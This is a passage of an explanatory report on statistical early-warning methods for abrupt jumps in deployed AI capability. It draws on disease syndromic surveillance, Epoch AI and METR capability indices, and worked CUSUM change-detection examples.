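# Statistical early warning for sudden jumps in deployed AI capability

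## From disease outbreaks to AI capability: the idea and its terms

In syndromic surveillance, public health officials monitor unspecific signs of disease, such as symptoms or drug sales, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. If unusually many people come to a city's hospitals with a fever on the same day, the health department can start investigating while the laboratory tests are still running. Researchers have recently begun to apply this approach to artificial intelligence (AI). People keep records of software flaws, cyber-attacks, unemployment claims, share prices and news of AI-related harm. An abrupt improvement in AI systems, or a sudden spread of AI-assisted crime, might change those records enough to trigger a statistical alarm.

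The proposal is at an early stage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied outbreak methods to published reports of AI incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page calls on the US Congress to set up an early warning system for new AI-enabled threats. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists signs of progress that decision-makers could track, including economic ones, but cautions against treating them as automatic triggers for a response.

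### Fever in New York's emergency rooms

New York City started its electronic system in November 2001, two months after the attacks on the World Trade Center, partly to catch a biological attack early. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the system's first year. Each morning, 39 emergency departments sent the city a file on the previous day's patients. The file contained each patient's age, sex, home zip code and chief complaint, the patient's own account of what is wrong, typed as free text. A program searched this text for key words, including misspellings, and assigned each visit to a single category such as fever or vomiting. The program made mistakes, such as counting "denies fever" as a fever, and staff changed the rules when they found them.

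The analysts then took the ratio of fever visits to unrelated visits over the last one, two or three days and compared it with the ratio over a two-week reference period. Using a ratio kept a day with more visits of every kind from looking like an outbreak. Software calculated the probability of a recent ratio that extreme if nothing had changed, and raised a signal when the probability fell below 1%. At that threshold, each category should produce about one false signal every 100 days, a workload the investigators could sustain.

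New York City's first citywide signal of the winter came on 25 December 2001, for respiratory complaints, and fever signals followed within six days. These were the city's earliest sign of that season's influenza, two weeks ahead of the rise in positive laboratory samples and three weeks ahead of reports from physicians who track flu-like illness. In *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004), a conference volume of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), city health official Kelly Henning calls this head start *t*, the number of days between detection from symptoms and detection from diagnoses. There is a head start because people feel unwell before they are ill enough to get a definite diagnosis. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of US emergency departments now send data to a national program of this kind. But *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari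 and colleagues, found that the city's systems had not caught smaller, contained outbreaks any earlier than ordinary reporting did.

Data that arrive sooner are also less precise. *Evaluating the New York City Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance* points out that such data show who seeks care but not what disease they have. Henning warns that drug sales and absence from work, which some cities also track, probably respond to weather and holidays as well as illness.

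### The vocabulary of detection

In a hypothetical city, hospitals see about 100 patients with fever on an ordinary winter day. That number is the baseline, the value expected in a data series if nothing unusual has happened. Daily counts typically differ from it by about 10 if patients fall ill independently, so the health department raises an alarm only at 125 or more. Chance alone produces a count that high roughly once in 100 days, and the resulting alarm is a false alarm.

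Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off an alarm. If the count reaches 125 in eight of ten influenza waves, the sensitivity is 80%. Raising the threshold to 140 would cause fewer false alarms but miss more waves. Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. If influenza starts adding patients on Monday and the count first reaches 125 on Friday, the delay is four days. Part of that is reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. Reporting delay is short for fever visits. In New York, the morning files were typically more than 90% complete for the previous day, according to *Monitoring the Impact of Influenza by Age*.

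The base rate is how often real events occur in a given period, regardless of any alarms. For influenza waves, it is about one a winter. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event of the kind sought, so it depends on what the system is meant to detect. In New York's first year of monitoring, 21 of 22 citywide fever signals fell in periods of peak influenza activity. Counting each signal separately, the positive predictive value was 95% for detecting influenza, but zero for detecting a biological attack. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, notes that the predictive value stays near zero as long as an attack is extremely unlikely. The same problem applies to monitoring for rare jumps in AI capability.

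### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is an abrupt rise in what AI systems can do. It can be a one-off step above the earlier trend or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Let *C(t)* be some measure of capability in month *t*, and let the change happen in month *τ*. Then

C(t) = a + b·t                          before τ
C(t) = a + b·t + δ + γ·(t − τ)    from τ onward

where *a* is the starting level, *b* the old monthly rate of progress, *δ* the size of the step and *γ* the increase in the rate. The two forms differ in how soon anyone could see them. A step is there in full on the first day. A change of slope starts from nothing: if progress goes from 1 point a month to 1.5, capability is only one point above the old trend after two months, and six points above it after a year. Even a perfect detector would therefore need longer to find it.

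Data from the outside world can at best reflect deployed capability, which is what AI systems can do in the hands of the people or organizations using them. This excludes unreleased systems that nobody outside the developer uses. An indirect signal is a record of effects, such as unemployment claims, from which one might infer a change in deployed capability.

A wave of misuse differs from a capability jump because it needs no new capability. Fraudsters can copy a trick from one another, or somebody can package an old model in a form that takes no skill to use. Abraham and colleagues faced this problem with deepfake fraud, in which criminals impersonate people with synthetic video or audio. To separate growth in the number of equipped users from growth in harm per user, they estimated an installed base of deepfake software from the popularity of eight open-source projects on GitHub, a site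 where programmers share code. A health department would want to know about either kind of growth. But a surge in fraud with year-old tools, though it harms people, is a false alarm for someone trying to detect a capability jump. Conversely, a model may become much better at mathematics without any effect on crime.

### From a capability to a published record

Buehler and colleagues measure the timeliness of disease surveillance along a chain of events: exposure, symptoms, a visit or purchase, data capture and processing, an alert, an investigation, and a public health intervention. The steps before the alert have a close counterpart in AI. A capability exists, someone gets access to it and uses it, the use has an effect, and someone records the effect and publishes the record.

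A model can exist well before the public can use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. The AI company Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models may never be released. Mills (2026) reports employees' fears about the safety of such models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Access also doesn't reach everyone at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the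 best closed models by four months on average. A sudden jump in capability inside a company can therefore reach the world as several smaller jumps spread over half a year. A price cut or a launch in a new country, by contrast, widens access without any change in capability.

Use is harder to observe than access. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system or how many conversations they have with it. If usage doubles, harms and benefits may double too, which would look like a jump in capability.

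Much of the signal can disappear between use and effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 software developers by matching each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, the number of saved code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps did not. They favor the explanation that people still have to review code and manage releases, and AI output is a poor substitute for that work. An analyst who tracked only app use would have missed the large rise in code changes. The signal is weaker still in totals that include developers who don't use the tools. If one developer in five adopts them, a 30% gain among adopters adds only about 6% to all releases.

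An effect then has to enter a record. A hospital registers every patient, but most AI harms have no equivalent of the admissions desk. Mengesha and colleagues describe the legal duties to report as narrow: the European Union requires reports of "serious incidents" for certain systems, California's law covers a handful of developers and catastrophic-scale events, and as of May 2026 no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York had mandated AI-specific reports. Public databases fill the gap with news stories, which favor dramatic events reported in English. Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues conclude that a raw count mixes three quantities, roughly

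recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Doubling any one of the three terms doubles the count. Only the middle term reflects what the systems do, and even that term can rise because safeguards got worse.

Incomplete recording makes a jump harder to detect even when the recorded share is constant. Suppose 300 cases of some harm occur each month, and a jump doubles the risk for the third of users who have the new model, raising the total to 400. With complete records, the excess of 100 is nearly six times the usual random scatter, so it is easy to detect. If only one case in ten is recorded, the count rises from 30 to 40, and chance alone produces a count that high about once every two years.

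Publication is the last delay, and it is far longer for AI data than for fever data. The self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues drew from a public database had a mean reporting delay of 170 days. Some records are never published, because the European authorities that receive serious-incident reports have no mandate to share them publicly.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

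An influenza wave begins with a few cases and grows by contagion, so an alarm in the first week can help while most people are still healthy. A model release reaches millions of users at once, and Mengesha and colleagues put the number of general-purpose AI users since 2022 in the billions. A release is more like a biological attack that exposes a whole city in an afternoon, the event syndromic surveillance was originally meant to catch. Buehler and colleagues note that a mass exposure and a person-to-person outbreak of the same size differ in how easily a system can detect them. Even after an attack, however, the disease takes time to incubate, and mild symptoms come before severe ones. Nobody has shown that AI harms follow this order, with small, common effects reliably preceding large ones. Waves of misuse fit the disease model better, because criminals do learn techniques from one another.

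Baselines also differ. Fever visits change little over fourteen days, and influenza returns every winter, so a health department can tune its detector on past seasons. AI capability and use both keep rising, and fourteen quarterly data points reach back three and a half years, to systems hardly comparable with today's.

The most awkward difference is that somebody usually knows about a new AI capability already, because developers test their models before release, whereas hospitals cannot study a new virus before the first patient falls ill. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and reports that half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment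 Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that US and EU rules focus on systems offered to outside users. The direct remedy is disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sets out what companies could publish about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models. A page of such disclosure might well be more useful than years of unemployment statistics. But FAS argues that dangerous capabilities, for example in cyber-attack or biology, can arise unpredictably and go undetected both during development and after deployment. Indirect signals are most likely to work for abilities that the developer overlooked or concealed and that outsiders are already using.

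### Three tests for a data source

A data source is useful for early warning only if a jump in capability leaves a visible trace in it before direct testing or an announcement reveals the jump. An analyst must also be able to tell that trace apart from the effects of other causes.

Emergency-room data did well on the first two with influenza, which brought in many patients two weeks before laboratories saw a rise. They did less well on the third, as three of the 22 citywide respiratory signals coincided with an increase in asthma visits. In the coding data of Demirer and colleagues, the trace is very large, but attributing it to AI took matched comparison groups and private Microsoft usage records that a public monitor would not have. The coding data fail on timing because the effects followed the major model launches, which the companies had already announced.

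## How often capability jumps occur, and how quickly direct tests show them

The sooner direct tests show a jump, the earlier an indirect signal must come to be useful. In a direct test, researchers score AI models' answers on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. Such tests can show within weeks or months that a new model is well above the earlier trend, but they have taken about a year or longer to show a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Past test results also give a rough idea of how often jumps occur, and this base rate is needed to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct.

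### Two measures of capability

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones solve almost all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

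P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j · (θ_i − b_j)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from the table of results. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI stretches the scale to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

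METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% probability. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about 6 minutes in February 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached almost five hours, though the published confidence interval runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

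### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the index using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, keeping only the 17 points at which the best score rose. It fitted two straight lines that met at each of 5,000 possible break dates, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

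Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The evidence favored two lines by about 13 to 1. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the data, and 90% of them favored two lines. That is fairly strong support from 17 data points, but the size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes.

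Epoch AI's analysis includes a model released on 17 December 2025, so it was published no earlier than that. It dates the break to April 2024, which means the break went unreported on the index for at least 20 months. METR noticed a faster trend in its time horizons in March 2025, eleven months after Epoch AI's date for the break.

The April 2026 report put the acceleration to a harder test. It covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

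- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models
- a line with at most one bend, at a date chosen by the computer
- five smooth curves that can accelerate: log-augmented, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic

It judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. This method fits each curve to the data up to some date, predicts the next six months of results, and records the error. It then adds one more observation and repeats. A curve that bends to follow random scatter predicts poorly, because that pattern does not continue into the following months.

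Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Epoch AI found both a one-off step and a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it sped up abruptly.

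On WeirdML V2, a single straight line performed best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in training, so the acceleration may not extend to such work. But the benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test for a break could easily miss a real one. If five record-setting models appear in a year, each scattered by about 2 points around the true line, the slope estimated from them has a 90% margin of roughly 6 points a year, almost as large as the whole increase on the ECI.

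### When did it happen?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break on the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The METR series instead shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI gives no interval for that date, but its data allow a rough one. Fifteen models in the METR series set a record on release. Two joined lines through the logarithms of their time horizons fit best with a break in October 2024, with an approximate 90% interval from mid-April 2024 to mid-March 2025. The evidence for any break also depends heavily on the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Akaike criterion favors two lines over one by about 14 to 1 with that model included, but by only about 3 to 1 without it.

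The method can also put the date too early, because joined lines cannot represent a step and fitting them will place the bend months before it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's interval. In a newer analysis, with data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day of that release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. In the notation of the formula for a jump, *δ* is 4.7 points and *γ* is about 8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. If the true date was September, the reporting gap on the index shrinks from 20 months to 15.

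Someone who had the index at the time could have noticed the jump sooner. In mid-September 2024, the upper limit of the 90% prediction interval around the line for non-reasoning models was about 137.7, so o1-mini, at 136.6, was still inside it. The full o1 model scored 142.7 on 17 December, well above the limit of 139.2 by then. The detection delay would have been three months, but this estimate is optimistic because Epoch AI calculated the intervals with later data. Detection would have taken longer if the slope had changed without a step. An extra 7 points a year takes about nine months to move capability 5 points above the old line, and 5 points is roughly half the width of the prediction interval.

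The index has had no second break so far. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 set the latest record on 9 June 2026 with 162.5 points, half a point above the trend. No model released by mid-August beat it, but the record was still within the trend's range.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump in 2026 is missing from those data. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partner organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a specialized index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5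 was about three months ahead.

*How good is Mythos?* pools several security tests and reaches a very different result, a median estimate within a month of the trend. Its strongest evidence is CyberGym, a benchmark on which models try to crash programs with known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, because the best models are so close to the highest achievable score that the benchmark can no longer separate them. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview. The newer benchmarks that still leave room for improvement show a large gap, so Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for writing exploits.

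No comparable unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities surged after the release, but spending on finding them rose at the same time.

Anthropic's own version of the ECI covers more than security. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, the company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend. By these figures, capability also jumped outside security, but by less, and at first the jump was limited to one model with few users.

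Epoch AI published its assessment of Mythos Preview on 11 June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. An indirect signal would have to be very fast to come before that assessment, and faster still to come before the announcement.

### A faster pace inside one company

Slower changes leave more room for early warning. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, they concluded that the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure from Anthropic's index as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.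 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

Even with internal data, a year passed before the public had a careful estimate. In June 2026, eight months into the acceleration, Anthropic released a system card for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In it, the company still described the model's AI research abilities as on the expected trendline and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning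 threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet its formal criterion for dramatic acceleration, which requires roughly doubling the fastest earlier rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met this criterion.

It isn't clear that this was a new jump for the industry. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread with posts as late as November 2026, breaks the ECI down by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each only once. On this view, the overall frontier followed OpenAI first and then Anthropic, which may simply have gained the benefit of reasoning training a year later. METR instead tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but the evidence for this estimate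 is largely redacted. The shape of the change is also uncertain, because *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's data well.

Later changes may take longer to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

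### Could the breaks be artifacts?

Critics of such indexes object that the scales are partly a matter of convention. In the formula with *a* = 1, a rise from 73% to 88% correct counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another formula might fit the results about as well but stretch one part of the scale, which can make a bend in the trend appear or disappear.

Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. An index that increasingly relies on these benchmarks could rise faster without any broad improvement in capability. The METR series might have the same problem, because stronger models move from very short tasks to longer ones of a different type. If so, its agreement with the ECI would be weak confirmation.

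Part of the finding holds despite the first objection, because stretching a scale never changes the order of the scores. No model without reasoning beat o1-mini's September 2024 score until GPT-4.5 did in late February 2025, more than five months later. Only the doubling of the slope depends on the units, so the step remains. For the time horizon, the distortion may hide some of the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the easier range before the October 2024 break and have been in the harder range since.

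Order does not correct for a biased choice of tests. The straight line on WeirdML V2 is what one would expect if the acceleration were limited to the skills that newer benchmarks emphasize. The evidence supports a real jump in mathematics and programming in 2024, followed by faster progress, though how much faster is uncertain. Whether other abilities also jumped is unknown.

### How many jumps a year?

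The number of jumps depends on what counts as one. The table counts changes in the rate of progress over the ECI record since December 2021, and steps over the better-documented period since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The ranges assume that jumps occur independently at a constant average rate.

| Definition of a jump | Events | Years | Per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise in the rate of progress of the industry's best models | 1 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.01–1.0 |
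| The same at any one leading developer | 2 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.08–1.3 |
| A step of at least six months' progress, on a general or specialized index | 2 or 3 | 3.5 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.1–2.2 |
| A step of at least twelve months' progress | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0–0.9 |

The two clear steps of six months or more are the first reasoning models and, in security, Mythos Preview. GPT-4 is a borderline case. It was 3.2 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or six months of progress, but that line begins with GPT-4 and includes no earlier models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) does note that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Lowering the threshold to three months would add GPT-5.5 on the security index. Adding specialized indexes for biology or persuasion would probably also raise the count, because jumps could occur on more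 indexes.

Older technologies offer a larger sample, but of jumps far bigger than any of the AI events in the table. In a survey published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One was the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per kilogram. If the trends covered a hundred years each on average, that would be one event per 370 years of observation. This probably overstates the frequency, since the group looked for trends in which people suspected a sudden jump.

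Under the first three definitions, jumps of the size seen since 2021 have occurred 0.2 to 0.9 times a year, which implies a chance of roughly 2% to 7% in any given month. Each figure is based on only one to three events, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

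## Detecting a shift in one data series: CUSUM and related methods

An indirect signal is usually a series of numbers, such as a monthly count of newly reported software vulnerabilities. The numbers rise and fall by chance, so each month an analyst has to decide whether the latest ones indicate a lasting change. Most methods for deciding this come from industrial quality control, where manufacturers had the same problem with measurements of their products.

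### Why a limit of three standard deviations is slow

Suppose a security agency normally receives about 100 vulnerability reports a month, with a standard deviation of 10. Statisticians put different series on a common scale by subtracting the baseline from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. The result is called *z*, so a month with 115 reports has *z* = 1.5.

The simplest detector is the control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. It raises an alarm whenever *z* is above 3 or below −3, here more than 130 reports or fewer than 70. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance in 0.27% of months, so the mean time until an alarm, called the average run length, is 370 months.

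Suppose the true level rises to 110 and stays there. The limit of 130 is still two standard deviations above the new level, so only 2.3% of months cross it. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the chart takes 44 months on average to detect this shift, and 155 months to detect one half as large. The delay is long because the alarm depends only on the latest month. Twelve months in a row at 112 would not trigger it, although without a shift, twelve months in a row above 100 would occur by chance only once in 4,096 tries.

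A Shewhart chart detects large shifts faster than small ones, taking two months on average for a shift of three standard deviations. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also gives the best chance of catching a change in the period in which it happens. It is a poor choice only when the change is small and lasting.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the excesses over the baseline from one period to the next. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, starts at *S₀* = 0 and follows the rule

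S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)          alarm when S_t > h

CUSUM subtracts the allowance *k* every month, so the sum tends to fall while nothing has changed. The sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a quiet year cannot cancel out a later rise. An alarm is raised when the sum exceeds the threshold *h*. Both *k* and *h* are in standard deviations, and a common choice for *k* is 0.5.

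Here are eight invented months for the agency, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4:

| Month | Reports | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 94 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 102 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 113 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 116 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 107 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 119 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 114 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

In month 2 the sum would be −0.7, so it resets to zero. It climbs from month 4 and passes 4 in month 8. No single month's value comes near the Shewhart limit of 130.

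The chart also gives a rough date and size for the change. The best estimate of when it began is month 4, the month after the last zero. The five counts since then average 113.8, which probably overestimates the new level because an alarm is most likely to come just after a few counts that were high by luck.

To look for decreases as well, analysts run a second, mirror-image chart. The two charts' false alarms add up, so the mean time between false alarms halves.

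### Where the formula comes from

The CUSUM is a repeated likelihood ratio test. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the mean of *z* has risen to *δ* and that it is still 0. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the ratio for one observation is

ln[f₁(z) / f₀(z)] = z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δ · (z − δ/2)

which explains the allowance: for a shift of size *δ*, the right *k* is *δ*/2. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, carries out the same algebra for a whole sample, starting from Abraham Wald's sequential test of the 1940s. In that test, an inspector adds up the log-ratios as items arrive and stops as soon as the total clearly favors one hypothesis.

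If the analyst knew that a change could only have begun in month 4, adding up the terms from month 4 onward would be enough. Since the date is unknown, the CUSUM uses whichever starting month gives the largest total. There is no need to try them all. The best starting month so far remains the best as long as its total is positive, and once the total turns negative, it is better to start afresh. This gives

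W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln[f₁(z_t) / f₀(z_t)])

which is Page's rule multiplied by *δ*. With *δ* = 1 the two are identical. The final value of 4.4 in the example means that the last five counts are *e*^4.4, or about 81, times as probable if the level rose by one standard deviation in month 4 as if it never rose. These are not odds of 81 to 1 that a change occurred, partly because the calculation picked the most favorable month, and partly because it takes no account of how rare changes are.

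### Average run lengths

Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. David Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives for a one-sided chart, shows by how much:

ARL ≈ [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²),     b = h + 1.166

The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, *b* is 5.166 and exp(5.166) is 175.2. Subtracting 5.166 and 1 leaves 169.0, and dividing by 0.5 gives 338 periods between false alarms. With *h* = 5, the result is 938. Replacing *k* with *k* − *δ* gives the delay in detecting a shift of size *δ*. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 8 periods to detect at *h* = 4 and about 10 at *h* = 5.

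The software company SAS publishes more exact values. They differ from the formula by less than 1% with no change and for shifts of up to one standard deviation, but are 3% to 5% higher for a shift of two:

| h (k = 0.5) | No change | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

A two-sided CUSUM with *h* = 5 goes 465 periods on average between false alarms, compared with 370 for the Shewhart chart. It also detects a shift of one standard deviation sooner, in 10 periods on average, while the Shewhart chart takes 44. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 periods against 2.6, so many practitioners run both.

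The table uses *k* = 0.5, which is right for a shift of one standard deviation. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* raised to about 8.45, false alarms are as rare as in the bottom row. By Siegmund's formula, detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations then takes about 31 periods instead of 38, but detecting a shift of 1 takes 12 instead of 10. A moderately wrong guess about the size of the shift therefore delays detection somewhat, but the chart remains useful.

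### Could another method be much faster?

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible date of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore asked which rule does best in the worst case, when both the date and the observations before it are as unfavorable as they can be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain his result. Among all rules with a mean time between false alarms of at least *γ*, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

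delay ≈ ln γ / I

when *γ* is large, and the CUSUM achieves it. *I* is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, which for a normal series is *δ*²/2. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every *γ*, not just for large ones. For a CUSUM the worst case is a change that begins while the sum is at zero, so the delays in the table are already worst-case averages.

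Both theorems assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Under those assumptions, they rule out any large improvement from a different algorithm. Faster detection requires either accepting more false alarms or monitoring a series in which the change is larger relative to the noise.

### What this means for monthly data

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, *I* is 0.5, and doubling the time between false alarms adds 1.4 months to the delay. Raising *h* from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds two months to the delay.

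The remaining delay is long by the standards of AI. A monitor set to give about one false alarm in ten years (*h* = 3) takes more than six months to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At one false alarm every three years (*h* = 2), it takes about four and a half months. Any reporting delay adds to these times. Direct tests took two to three months to show the steps of 2024 and 2026. Monitoring a monthly series can match that speed only if the shift is around two standard deviations or more.

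CUSUM compares more favorably with direct tests for detecting a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which those tests took a year or longer to establish. If such an increase raises a series by another 0.1 standard deviations each month, a CUSUM with *h* = 4 would, without noise, cross its threshold in month 14, which is at least competitive with the direct tests.

CUSUM is too slow to be useful for detecting very small shifts in monthly data. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see on a plot of the data. Their CUSUM detected it after 60 observations, but that run was lucky. For the same settings, Siegmund's formula gives an average of about 250 observations, or two decades of monthly figures.

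Weekly data are useful mainly for large jumps, which the analyst can detect without waiting for the month to end. They help less with smaller rises. Weekly counts are noisier relative to their size, so a lasting rise of one monthly standard deviation is only about 0.48 weekly standard deviations. With the same ten years between false alarms, such a rise takes about 28 weeks to detect, which is still more than six months.

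Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a chart with an average run length of ten years has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within five years. The chance is much higher for an agency that runs dozens of charts.

### Shifts of unknown size or date

Several other detectors relax the assumption that the analyst knows what to look for. The easiest to explain to a non-statistician is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

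E_t = λ·z_t + (1 − λ)·E_{t−1}

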